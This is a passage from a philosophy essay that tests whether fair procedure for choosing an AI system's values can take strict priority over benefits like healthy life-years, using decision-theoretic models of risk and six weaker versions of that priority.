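One reply is to apply the limit to the whole series, so that the risks of earlier revisions count toward it. To keep the total risk of a hundred revisions below 1 percent, the developer would have to keep each one below about 0.01 percent. Huemer answers with criminal trials. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is always wrong, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the acceptable limit. Over millions of trials, the courts will still almost certainly exceed the limit, so a large country could have hardly any criminal justice.

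It is also unclear whose decisions should count. If everyone's decisions count, a developer might have to cancel a careful revision because a rival had been careless. If only the developer's own decisions count, an established company might be forbidden to make a change that a new company could make using the same process. Huemer finds the same oddity in juries, where jurors who had already convicted someone on slightly weak evidence would need stronger evidence the next time.

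Another reply is to limit the risk that each person is wronged, instead of the risk that anyone is. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a harmless civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a limit of 10 percent per person, the soldier may not shoot but may destroy the city. Similarly, if 200 million people commented on an AI system's values and the software was certain to lose a million comments at random, each person would face a 0.5 percent risk, so a limit of 1 percent per person would not rule out the software.

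A defender might instead apply the priority only to deliberate wrongs, since developers usually know their own intentions even when they can't be sure of their software. Huemer considers a similar use of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentionally harming the innocent but sometimes permits harming them as a side effect. But people can intentionally harm someone who is only probably guilty. A developer may delete comments on purpose because they seem to come from bots. If each deleted comment has a 0.1 percent chance of coming from a real person, the developer again has to decide whether to accept no risk, any risk, or risk up to some limit.

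Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If a certain wrong has a finite weight W, a chance p of that wrong has weight p × W. Suppose W is 100 million life-years. S's risk is 0.09 percentage points higher than F's, so the extra risk has a weight of 90,000 life-years, less than the million that S brings. A hundred equal risks have a hundred times the weight of one, so it makes no difference whether the developer considers its revisions one at a time or all together.

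### Infinite disvalue and the three medicines

The simplest way to build strict priority into a calculation is to give the higher wrong infinite disvalue, so that no finite benefit can make up for it. Martin Smith uses an example to show how this approach handles risk. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three medicines that all cure the disease. The first has a 20 percent chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second a 1 percent chance, and the third a chance of one in 100 million, so the doctor should obviously use the third.

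The standard method for comparing options under risk multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a death has a value of minus infinity, the third medicine's expected value is one hundred-millionth of minus infinity, which is still minus infinity. The other two medicines and giving the patient nothing also have expected values of minus infinity. All four options tie, so the doctor may choose any of them.

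Options S and F tie in the same way, and so does an option in which the developer deletes the country's comments on purpose. This model was supposed to protect fair procedure absolutely, but it gives no protection once every option carries some risk.

### Separate scales, with small risks set aside

Lee-Stronach (2018) argues in *Morality Under Risk* that infinite values cause this trouble and that strict priority doesn't need them. Each outcome can instead have finite scores on two separate scales, and we compare the options' expected scores lexically, as in Hausner's theorem. If a death scores −1 on the first scale, the three medicines have expected scores of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on that scale, so the third ranks highest.

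Suppose deleting a country's comments also scores −1. Then S scores (−0.001, 1,000,000) and F scores (−0.0001, 0), so F ranks first. The scales give larger risks worse scores than smaller ones, but by themselves they are far too cautious, because any difference in risk outranks any number of life-years.

Lee-Stronach responds by leaving very unlikely possibilities out of the calculation. In the running example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for driverless cars, and pedestrians' lives come strictly before passengers' enjoyment. Raising the limit carries a 0.1 percent chance of an outcome that scores −1,000 for safety. Keeping it carries a 45 percent chance of one that scores −2. The expected safety scores are −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so she should keep it. But if she ignores any possibility less than one ninety-ninth as likely as the most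 likely alternative, the 0.1 percent chance is left out. Raising the limit then scores 0, so she should raise it.

By the same rule, the developer ignores the risk in both S and F, since even the larger risk is only 1 to 999. The options therefore tie on procedure, and S wins on life-years.

Lee-Stronach thinks the right cut-off varies between decisions, and is whichever one would lead a person with limited time and ability to best satisfy the priorities over the long run. Lee-Stronach grants that more capable agents might handle tiny probabilities easily, and then couldn't cite those limits as a reason to ignore them. Martin Smith disagrees, because even a perfect reasoner who counted every remote chance of a death would never get to consider anything less important.

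Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can also depend on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who must not kill civilians and each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. If Boris's did, it would hit a building with 100 people. Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. If both commanders ignore possibilities below 0.3 percent, Boris may not test his missile, but Doris may test hers, because she faces two possibilities of 0.2 percent each.

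A hundred revisions of an AI system's values raise the same problem. There is a 90.5 percent chance that none goes wrong and a 9.5 percent chance that at least one does, and nobody would ignore 9.5 percent. But the developer could list a separate possibility for each revision, in which only that revision goes wrong. Each possibility has about a 0.09 percent chance, so the developer could ignore all hundred.

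Lee-Stronach replies that a moral theory has to settle which description of the risks matters. It should list risks separately if it matters which particular people bear them, and group them if it matters only whether the wrong happens at all, as with a nuclear disaster. Once this is settled, the theory's advice is no longer contradictory. That is a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but a proceduralist still has to choose a description, and may well care both about which groups lose their say and about whether anyone does.

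Ignoring a risk also means ignoring easy ways to reduce it. Suppose that a free, instant check would lower S's risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. If the developer ignores both risks, S ranks the same with or without the check, and the model gives no reason to run it. Barrington makes this point with two otherwise equally good cars, one of which is much less likely to kill somebody. Martin Smith's version permits people to ignore small risks but doesn't require them to, so a developer may still run the check, but I think the developer ought to be required to run it.

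### Unlikely or abnormal?

Martin Smith keeps the separate scales but changes the test for which risks to ignore. In one example, ten million pills look alike, but ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. You are about to give one to a friend with a headache, and you ignore possibilities with a chance below one in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, so you should count it. But the chance of picking any particular pill is one in ten million, so if you list the pills separately, you can ignore every pill, poisoned or harmless, which leaves no outcomes to calculate with.

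Smith therefore proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation if they happened. If a sober driver in a working car had a fatal crash on a short trip to the pharmacy, we would look for an explanation, such as the driver fainting or somebody tampering with the brakes. But if you picked a pill at random from a pile that included a poisoned one, and got the poisoned one, no special explanation would be needed. On this account, you may ignore the risk of the crash but not the risk of the poison, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

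Describing an outcome more precisely doesn't make it more abnormal. Someone who walks unprotected into a ward full of contagious patients is very unlikely to catch the disease in any given second, but catching it in that second would need no special explanation.

Whether the developer may ignore a 0.1 percent risk therefore depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose the software would delete the comments only if two tested backup systems failed together. Such a failure would need explaining, so the developer may ignore the risk and choose S. But suppose the 0.1 percent is the chance that a panel of 687 people chosen by lot includes nobody from a minority that makes up 1 percent of the population. That would be bad luck of a kind that needs no explanation, so the developer must count the risk, and if F has a larger panel, F comes first.

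This distinction is attractive because a developer seems more responsible for a risk that is a normal part of its method than for a freak accident. But it makes strict priority very demanding for any process that uses a lottery, as citizens' assemblies often do. With 2,000 members, the chance of leaving out the minority falls to about one in 500 million. A strict ranking would still require the larger panel, even if recruiting it meant losing a million life-years. The developer could reserve seats for this minority, but not for every small group that might have something to say.

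Smith's test also prevents abnormal risks from adding up. If two outcomes would each need a special explanation, "one or the other happens" needs just as much explanation as the less abnormal of the two. A hundred revisions are therefore no riskier, in this sense, than the riskiest one among them. This removes Huemer's problem with limits, but it also lets a developer ignore a very large combined risk. After 5,000 revisions with a 0.1 percent chance of an abnormal failure in each, the chance of at least one serious wrong is 99.3 percent, and the developer may still ignore it. Smith admits that a very probable outcome can count as negligible on this account, calls this troubling and leaves it for later work. People could require more abnormality before ignoring an outcome when the stakes are high, but the degree of abnormality still wouldn't reflect how many people get hurt. *Uncertainty,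 Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that abnormality has no place in any theory of how people ought to decide.

### Limiting what benefits can add up to

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend strict priority with ordinary expected utility, which uses one scale and counts every probability. They cap the total value of the lesser good. For example, each further headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total never reaches the value of a life.

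Suppose that a serious procedural wrong subtracts 1,000 points and that all the welfare an option could bring adds less than 10. A 1 percent risk of the wrong subtracts 10 points, so no benefit can justify it. This model therefore limits risk while still counting every risk and benefit. S's risk subtracts 1 point and F's subtracts 0.1, so the developer should choose S if a million life-years are worth more than 0.9 points. The free check is also worth running, because it reduces the expected loss by 0.9 points.

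Combining decisions still causes a problem, but in a new form. In each of the two decisions with a 0.6 percent risk, the risk subtracts 6 points. Suppose that each decision on its own also brings a benefit worth 8 points, so that either one alone is worthwhile. If the developer makes both, the total deduction is 12 points and the combined benefit must be less than 10, so the developer should not make both.

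In a similar case from Lee-Stronach's thesis, a donor can spend $1,000 on curing headaches, worth 5 points, or on a poor charity that has a 1 percent chance of saving a life, worth 0.1 points. The donor cures the headaches and then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, curing more is worth only about 0.001 points, so the charity is now the better choice. If they don't count, curing headaches is still better. If past choices never counted, the donor could gain value by giving in instalments, because each instalment would start again at full value. A developer could likewise raise the value of a release by splitting it into a hundred smaller ones. But if past choices always counted, the value of curing a headache today would depend on everything the donor had done before.

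Lee-Stronach suggests counting choices together when they concern claims that compete over time, as when a donor repeatedly passes over the same person at risk of malaria. On that approach, a developer should presumably count its revisions together if each puts the same people's say at risk. Lee-Stronach calls the approach only a sketch of a solution.

Barrington finds another fault in the ceiling when there are more than two levels of priority. Suppose not killing comes first, saving lives second and money third. The value of saving lives then needs a ceiling too, so that no number of lives saved can justify killing someone. The president of a charity can save five million lives by going to work. If he drives a slightly more expensive car, he will save one more life at a cost of a dollar. Because the value of saving five million lives is already close to the ceiling, saving the extra life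 can be worth less than the dollar.

### Rule out the worst risks first

Barrington draws five requirements from cases like this. The cases are all about a man called Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill and is choosing how to get to work.

| Requirement | What Gary should do |
|---|---|
| No benefit can justify a large enough risk | Stay at home if his only car is very unsafe |
| A good enough benefit can justify a small enough risk | Drive to work if he has a well-maintained car |
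| Graver wrongs count for more | Avoid an equally reliable car that would launch the world's nuclear weapons if it crashed |
| Likelier wrongs count for more, even if all the chances are small | Take a self-driving car that is safer still and costs nothing extra |
| Higher duties come before lower ones | Pay a dollar more for a car that captures enough carbon to save a life |

If a wrong carries an infinite penalty, a small risk of it counts as much as a large one, and a slight wrong counts as much as a grave one. Separate scales with a cut-off leave Gary indifferent between the safe car and the safer one, and a ceiling can lead him to keep the dollar.

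Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, has two stages. People first rule out every option whose expected violation of duty is too great, whatever its benefits. Then they choose the remaining option with the highest expected value, counting benefits and any remaining risk to duty. If there are several levels of duty, they repeat the first stage for each level, starting at the top. Barrington models Rawls's theory this way, with liberty at the top, help for the least advantaged below it, and everyone else's interests below that.

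To apply this to the developer, suppose one point equals one healthy life-year, deleting a country's comments scores −10 million, and the first stage rules out any option whose expected duty score is below −100,000, which again limits the risk to 1 percent. S scores −10,000 and F scores −1,000, so both pass. Adding the life-years brings S to 990,000, and S wins. If S brought only 5,000 life-years, its total would be −5,000 and F would win. If S's risk were 2 percent, the first stage would rule it out even if it brought a billion life-years.

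This is the best of the four models for the developer's choice. It has a firm limit, and below that limit it still takes account of how likely and how serious the wrong is. But Huemer's problem remains, because two decisions at 0.6 percent score −60,000 each and pass the first stage, while together they score −120,000 and fail. Barrington also leaves open what to do when every option fails the first stage, which could easily happen to a developer that has only poor ways of consulting the public.

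The model can also recommend an act that would be wrong whatever the facts are. Barrington imagines a gun with a hundred chambers, one of them loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger kills Amber and not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty one is in place, pulling it only frightens her. You may not pull the trigger if you know the chamber is loaded, and you have no reason to if you know it is empty. If you don't know, the chance of killing Amber is small, and the deaths you might prevent can make pulling the trigger the right choice. Barrington sees reasonable arguments on both sides about whether this is a fault.

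The hardest case for Barrington involves chance devices. Suppose a developer could bring about a huge benefit by rigging its consultation, which the first stage rules out. The developer could instead toss seven coins and rig the consultation only if they all land heads, which has a 0.8 percent chance and so falls under the limit. By the numbers above, this plan beats an honest consultation whenever rigging would bring more than ten million extra life-years. Barrington concedes that this result is difficult to justify, and doubts that anyone who permits small risks and forbids large ones can avoid it.

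### Does risk refute the strict ranking?

Risk refutes the model with infinite disvalue and makes a ban on all risk impossible to follow, but it doesn't show that strict priority is incoherent. Lee-Stronach points out that a theory can classify an act as wrong and still rank the ways of doing it. Someone forced to play Russian roulette on another person should choose five bullets over six, though both are terrible. A lexical ranking compares options in this way, so it can always recommend the one with the least risk to fair procedure. If it uses separate scales, its advice is consistent in every case, though often much too cautious.

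All the repairs that make it less cautious let the developer choose S in at least some versions of the new case. In the original early-release case, the loss of the day is certain, so it can't be ignored as unlikely or abnormal, and separate scales still select F with either Lee-Stronach's cut-off or Martin Smith's. Defenders then have to explain why a developer could run a 0.1 percent risk of silencing a whole country to gain a million life-years, but could not close its consultation one second early for the same benefit. This pair of verdicts is odd because each resident loses, on average, about two hours of a ninety-day comment period to the risk, which is far more than a second.

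Lazar and Lee-Stronach's ceiling and Barrington's filter can avoid this result if a trivial flaw gets a small penalty. If losing a day of comment scores −1,000, option S passes Barrington's first stage easily and wins at the second. But a large benefit then outweighs a small, certain loss of fairness, which a lexical ranking never allows. So risk by itself doesn't refute strict priority for fair procedure, but the models that handle risk best do so by giving up that priority for small flaws.

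## Which weaker versions escape the objection, and at what cost?

A defender of lexical priority can agree that the developer should choose option S in the early-release case, and revise the ranking so that it no longer forbids S. There are at least six ways to do this. Some still apply part of fair procedure before considering outcomes, so they remain lexical views. Others let outcomes count from the start, which makes them weighted views even if their supporters still speak of priority.

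### Legitimacy as all or nothing

The simplest repair replaces the procedure score with a pass-or-fail test. A process is either legitimate or not, and a minor flaw leaves it legitimate. If the full consultation and the one that is a day short both count as legitimate, F becomes (1, 0) and S becomes (1, 1,000,000). They tie on procedure, so the developer should choose S.

Many philosophers already think of legitimacy as all-or-nothing, though Brinkmann (2024) finds in *Degrees of Legitimacy* that most of them assume this view and few defend it. One reason they hold it is that they take legitimacy to be the right to rule, which a government either has or lacks. The political scientist Bruce Gilley (2006) observes that rulers and citizens also talk as if legitimacy were either present or absent, whereas political scientists mostly treat it as a matter of degree.

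Brinkmann examines several accounts of what it means for one government to be more legitimate than another, and finds problems with all of them. On one account, the more legitimate government has more rights over its citizens, but nobody can count such rights, since the right to tax could be one right or many. On another, legitimacy grows with the effect that a government may have on people's lives, but then a central government would become less legitimate by handing powers to its regions.

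These problems concern the right to rule, and they don't show that fairness is also all or nothing. Brinkmann distinguishes what legitimacy is from the conditions that give a government legitimacy, and those conditions could vary by degrees even if the right doesn't. Similarly, people in many countries gain the full right to vote at a set age, even though they mature gradually.

Somebody therefore has to draw a line, and cases near it look just like the early-release case. Suppose a consultation is legitimate if it lasts at least 80 days. No benefit, however large, could then justify cutting an 80-day consultation to 79 days, but a small saving on the hire of a hall could justify cutting 90 days to 80. All processes below the line would also be equally illegitimate, so a developer that could manage only 79 days would have no procedural reason to consult anyone.

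Adding more levels of legitimacy would soften that last result. Brinkmann mentions writers who distinguish minimal, intermediate and full legitimacy, but each extra level adds another threshold to argue about. Brinkmann also reports that Pettit allows for degrees of legitimacy but prefers an all-or-nothing notion for practical reasons. Those reasons may justify having a threshold somewhere, but if people put it where it is convenient, its position can't explain why a day on one side matters more than a million lives.

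This repair is still a lexical view. It just recognises only two levels of procedure.

### A tolerance margin

Under a tolerance margin, two options tie on procedure unless they differ by more than a set amount. If the margin is 0.01 and F and S differ by 0.001, they tie on procedure and S wins on outcomes.

A margin makes sense when nobody can measure the most important criterion very precisely. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer hires the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced one. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025) presents a program that works out, for example, what a rejected loan applicant could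 change to get the loan. The program compares possible answers on several aims in order of priority, and treats very small differences, such as those below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, as ties.

The problem arises when there is a third option. Suppose the developer can choose between X (1.000, 0), Y (0.994, 10) and Z (0.988, 20), where the second number is in thousands of healthy life-years.

| Options | Difference in procedure | What decides | Winner |
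|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.006 | Life-years | Y |
| Y and Z | 0.006 | Life-years | Z |
| X and Z | 0.012 | Procedure | X |

Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, so whichever option the developer picks, another one beats it. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder and uses a similar example about job applicants to show that it can produce cycles.

If the developer compares two of the options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which two it compares first. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y. The developer could get whichever option it liked by choosing the first pair, which is awkward for a rule about fair procedure.

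Tversky also found people who seemed to choose in this way. In one experiment, he picked eight Harvard students whose first answers suggested they might do so, and had them choose between pairs of gambles in five weekly sessions. The prizes ranged from $4.00 to $5.00, and smaller prizes came with better chances of winning. Six of the eight made choices that formed cycles. They tended to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart. One student described choosing this way and, when asked whether it might make the choices inconsistent, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

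In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence that people's preferences are intransitive. This doesn't affect the developer's problem, because the rule produces the cycle between X, Y and Z however people actually choose.

A margin also lets a developer dismantle a procedure bit by bit. A hundred cuts of 0.01, each made to gain a single life-year, would take the score from 1.000 to 0, because each new process ties with the one before it. Under a weighted view, each cut would at least need a gain large enough to outweigh it.

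The developer can avoid both problems by ruling out any option that scores more than 0.01 below the fairest one available, then choosing the one with the best outcome from the rest. Given X, Y and Z, it would rule out Z and choose Y. Without X, Y would be the fairest option and Z would be within 0.01 of it, so the developer would choose Z. A developer that wanted Z could therefore get it by never preparing X.

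Even then, a loss of 0.010 could matter less than one life-year while a loss of 0.011 mattered more than a billion life-years. In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight objects to a similar rule that gives absolute priority only to "nontrivial benefits" for badly off people. Knight finds it hardly plausible that a tiny increase in a benefit's size could take it from having almost no weight to outweighing any amount of benefit to people who already have enough.

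The margin leaves a lexical view for larger differences, but one that no longer puts the options in a consistent order.

### Priority up to an adequate level

Rawls later required a "fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties instead of the most extensive one, and a defender could treat procedure the same way. Making a process adequately fair would come before every benefit, but any fairness beyond that level would be weighed against other goods. If the adequate level is 0.95, F and S are both well above it, so the million life-years can be a sufficient reason to choose S. A developer that couldn't reach 0.95 would still have to get as close as possible, so a 79-day consultation would remain much better than none.

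Rawls's reasons for not maximising liberty also apply to procedure. He argues that the basic liberties let citizens develop and use their moral powers, but that nobody has a coherent idea of what using those powers as much as possible would mean. He thinks it would be absurd to count how often people affirm their aims, and "madness" to create more occasions for just actions so that people could perform more of them. Similarly, the fairness of voting is no reason to hold a referendum every day.

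*Having Enough of a Say* applies the idea of an adequate level to political power. It argues that people who don't believe everyone should have an equal say can still object to denying the vote to women, Black people or the propertyless, on the grounds that not everyone had enough of a say. This explains what was wrong with grave exclusions, but it explains insults less well. A minority that got one day less to comment than everyone else might have enough time and still have a serious complaint.

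Most published defences of strict priority up to a level concern people's welfare or their capabilities (what they are able to do and be). Sufficientarians think it is especially important for people to have enough, and many put this strictly before every other aim in distributing goods. Knight supposes that 100 units are enough. These sufficientarians must then prefer a world where two people have 100 units each to one where the first has 200 and the second has 99, even though the first person goes without 100 units so that the second can have one more. They must say the same even if billions of people each go without 100 units.

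The strongest objection to the repair is Knight's, which applies to procedure almost unchanged. If the adequate level is 0.95, a process that scores 0.950 and produces no benefit ranks above one that scores 0.949 and produces a million life-years. The repair has moved the early-release case from the top of the scale to the adequate level, where the verdict is just as hard to accept.

Reaching the required level might also leave no resources for anything else. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Widerquist (2010) points out that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always leave some people without enough. Strict priority would direct all discretionary spending to harder and harder cases, and nobody could consume anything above the minimum. Similarly, if an adequate consultation had to give every affected person a real chance to comment, the developer would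 always have someone left to find, such as speakers of a rare language. A defender can avoid this by specifying what the developer must offer, such as forms in fifty languages, instead of what every person must end up with.

In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) replies to Knight with a view that has several thresholds. People at the lowest can meet their basic needs, and people at the highest have more than enough for a very good life. Helping people below the lowest threshold comes strictly before helping people above the highest, but other conflicts can be settled by weighing. Timmer grants that a minor gain for one person below the lowest threshold would then outweigh an extra year of excellent life for each of a billion people above the highest. Timmer thinks defenders should keep the view despite this result, and adds that such choices hardly ever arise while hundreds of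 millions of people live in extreme poverty.

Someone could adapt this to value-setting by giving a minimum of fair procedure strict priority over luxuries for people who already live very well, while weighing it against saving lives. That would be much easier to accept than a single level, because a million deaths could always count against the procedure.

But the weighing threatens the strict part of the view. Suppose that saving enough lives can make up for losing the minimum of procedure, and that enough luxury can make up for failing to save those lives. If the ranking is transitive, enough luxury can then make up for losing the minimum of procedure, which the view was supposed to rule out. Timmer's view has the same problem, because benefits above the highest level can outweigh benefits just below it, and those can outweigh basic needs. A defender has to say that luxuries can make up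 for some of the benefits in between, but never for as many as it takes to outweigh a basic need. This is plausible when the benefits in between are lives, but much less plausible when they are slightly better holidays.

This repair is lexical below the adequate level and weighted above it.

### Protecting the core

Another repair gives strict priority to the core of a fair process and lets people weigh its details against outcomes. The core might include letting everyone affected take part on equal terms and requiring the developer to answer what they say. The length of the comment period, within reason, would be a detail. F and S then share a core, so the developer may choose S.

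The model is Rawls's distinction between restricting a liberty and regulating it. In discussing limits on campaign spending, Rawls says that rules regulating political speech must not restrict what people say, must not place an undue burden on any political group, and must be rationally designed for their purpose. The rules become unreasonable once people know of an equally effective alternative that is considerably less restrictive.

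A shorter comment period has nothing to do with the content of the comments. It might burden some people unfairly if, for example, volunteers can comment only at weekends and the lost day is a Sunday. It would fail the last condition if the developer could release the system on time and read the final day's comments the following week. The early-release case rules out that alternative, so S could pass all three conditions.

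The comparison is imperfect, however, because the spending limits that Rawls defends serve political liberty itself, by stopping rich people from drowning out everyone else. He contrasts them with a "general balancing of interests", in which any large enough advantage can justify restricting a liberty, and a million life-years is such an advantage. Since the lost day doesn't protect another part of the fair process, the defender has to say that it lies outside the core, where strict priority doesn't apply.

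This repair deals with insults better than an adequate level does, because it sorts flaws by kind instead of size. Giving one minority a day less than everyone else breaks the requirement of equal terms, however small the loss.

Its first drawback is that people will disagree about what belongs in the core. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a similar division for the behaviour of AI systems. Some aims are soft preferences, while others, such as privacy, can act as hard constraints, so that a helpful answer doesn't excuse a privacy violation. But they think context determines which aims are hard constraints, and that the difficulty often lies in working out which ones are and who has the authority to decide. Anyone defining the core of a fair process faces the same questions.

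Details can also add up to the core. Cutting one day from a 90-day consultation removes only a detail, but repeating that cut 90 times eliminates the consultation. At some point, losing another day must start to count as a loss of the core, which reintroduces the sharp line.

The deeper problem is that even a clear violation of the core can be very small. Suppose a kidnapper will kill a million hostages unless the developer rejects one person's comment. Rejecting it denies that person an equal part in the process, and an equal part belongs in the core if anything does. Strict priority for the core therefore requires the developer to accept the comment and let the hostages die. A defender could reply that the core requires only that nobody is excluded out of contempt or for the developer's own advantage. That would permit the rejection, but only by making the core depend on the reason for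 an exclusion, and the reason here is that a million lives matter more than one comment.

The repair is lexical for the core and weighted for the details.

### A cap on outcomes

A defender can limit how much outcomes count instead of changing how procedure counts. The previous section described such a cap as a way to handle risk, and it also works when everything is certain.

Suppose that a fully fair process is worth 1,000 points and that extra healthy life-years can add up to just under 100. If W is the number of life-years, an option's total is

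1,000 × L + 100 × W / (W + 1,000,000).

F scores 1,000. S loses 1 point for the missing day and gains 50 for the million life-years, so it wins with 1,049. But no benefit can make up for a loss of 0.1 or more in the procedure score, because such a loss subtracts at least 100 points. The cap therefore permits trivial cuts to procedure for large benefits and rules out grave ones. It creates no cycles, and there is no point on the scale where a slightly larger flaw suddenly outweighs everything.

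The drawback appears when people already have a great deal. Suppose that both options bring a billion life-years, and cutting a day of comment would bring a billion more. The first billion is worth about 99.90 points and both together about 99.95, so the second billion adds only 0.05 points, while losing the day subtracts 1. On this view, the developer should keep the day and give up a billion years of healthy life. This is the same verdict as in the early-release case, but the benefit given up is much larger.

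A cap is plausible for some goods. Knight describes a kind of sufficientarianism in which, past a certain point, having more of anything can't make a person better off in any way that matters to justice. But a limit on how much one person can gain doesn't limit the total, because there can always be more people. Knight also mentions the philosopher Roger Crisp's proposal that extra beneficiaries should matter less the better off they are. On that basis, someone could cap the value of comforts for people who live well, but not the value of saving people who would otherwise die young. Preventing enough of those deaths could then justify any loss of fair procedure.

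With or without that change, this is a weighted view. Outcomes count in every comparison, and the only reason they can't outweigh a large procedural loss is that their total weight is capped.

### A strict rule for people who can't be trusted to weigh

The last weaker version holds that what matters is a weighted combination of procedure and outcomes, but that developers must follow a strict rule never to cut a fair process for the sake of a benefit, because they would make too many mistakes if they did the weighing themselves.

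For example, suppose a developer believes that 100 different shortcuts in its consultations are worth taking. It is right about 20 of them, which would each gain 5,000 life-years, and wrong about the other 80, which would each do harm equal to losing 2,000. Taking all 100 would gain 100,000 life-years and lose the equivalent of 160,000, so a strict rule against all of them gives a better total result, even though it also forbids the 20 good ones.

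Taylor's suggestion that utilitarians might vote for a constitution with absolute rights has this two-level structure. A recent example from AI is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh in reaching an overall judgment, but also sets a few "hard constraints", things that Claude should never do. Anthropic wants Claude's ethics to operate within these constraints, and to give priority to safety, mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. This reason doesn't depend on safety being worth more than everything else. The constraints apply to an AI system's conduct, not to how its values were chosen, but the public could apply the same reasoning to developers, who may also have worse judgment than they think.

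Rawls's account of emergencies supports this kind of caution. He says that democracies have met serious emergencies without restricting political speech, and that some of the restrictions governments did impose were unnecessary and contributed nothing. His example is the United States, which held free elections in 1862–64, during the Civil War. On his view, officials can't justify restricting speech just by declaring a grave danger.

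The two-level view can defend the strict rule by its useful effects because it openly treats the rule as a policy. Knight discusses a reviewer's suggestion that some philosophers play down personal responsibility because politicians already make too much of it, and replies that choosing a theory of justice to help a political cause gets the order backwards. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that procedure really does outweigh everything because it would be useful if people believed so, but the two-level view makes no such claim.

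The strongest objection is that the rule exists to prevent mistakes, and in the early-release case choosing S is, by stipulation, not a mistake, so the reason for the rule disappears. Someone who followed the rule anyway, knowing that a million life-years would be lost, would "fetishize" procedure, in Taylor's word.

The strict rule's advantage depends heavily on such cases being rare. If just one of the 20 good shortcuts brought a million life-years, the rule would lose 935,000 life-years overall instead of saving 60,000. With these figures, the rule saves life-years overall only if a benefit that large turns up less than about once in 1,700 shortcuts.

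A defender can answer that an exception for cases of certainty would be useless, because developers would invoke it whenever they felt certain. This is a good reason not to let developers make the exception, but a court or regulator with no stake in the release could have the power to waive the rule when the benefit is vast and the flaw trivial. The developer would be bound as strictly as before, and the public could still get the million life-years. The arrangement depends on finding a body that judges better than the developer and can decide in time.

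This repair is a weighted view with a strict rule on top. The rule selects F even though the values behind it favour S. A waiver would let the developer act on those values.

### Leaving lexical priority behind

Some people who are drawn to strict priority may prefer a non-lexical view, such as a constraint that lapses in a catastrophe. On this view, the developer may not cut its consultation for ordinary benefits, but may do so once enough is at stake, say 100,000 life-years. This permits S. But the threshold should surely be lower for a lost day of comment than for a cancelled election, and if it rises with the size of the flaw, the view becomes very hard to distinguish from a weighted one.

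Rawls's own exception is much narrower. He would allow a government to restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when democratic institutions can't work or protect themselves, and only to preserve those institutions and the other basic liberties. A vast gain in health would not justify a restriction, and even a threat to destroy the state is not enough by itself.

The other possibility is that procedure and outcomes can't be compared. Zhou and colleagues group "incommensurable" aims with "non-tradeable" ones, as cases where adding up weighted scores goes wrong, but the two are different. A rule that privacy must never give way to helpfulness does compare them, and it ranks privacy higher. If fair procedure and life-years can't be compared, neither ranks higher, so the claim doesn't help a defender of strict priority, who needs fair procedure to rank above life-years.

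### The six repairs side by side

| Repair | Early-release case | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy is all or nothing | S | A sharp, disputable line, with every process below it tied | Lexical, with two levels of procedure |
| Tolerance margin | S | Cycles, and small cuts that add up to a total loss | Lexical beyond the margin, but not a consistent ranking |
| Priority up to an adequate level | S | The same objection returns at the adequate level | Lexical below the level, weighted above it |
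| Priority for the core | S | Disputes about the core, and one person's exclusion outweighs any benefit | Lexical for the core, weighted for the details |
| Cap on outcomes | S | Further lives count for almost nothing once the benefits are large | Weighted, with a ceiling |
| Strict rule for untrusted decision-makers | F under the rule, S under the values behind it | Gives up real benefits unless somebody reliable can waive it | Weighted, with a strict rule in practice |
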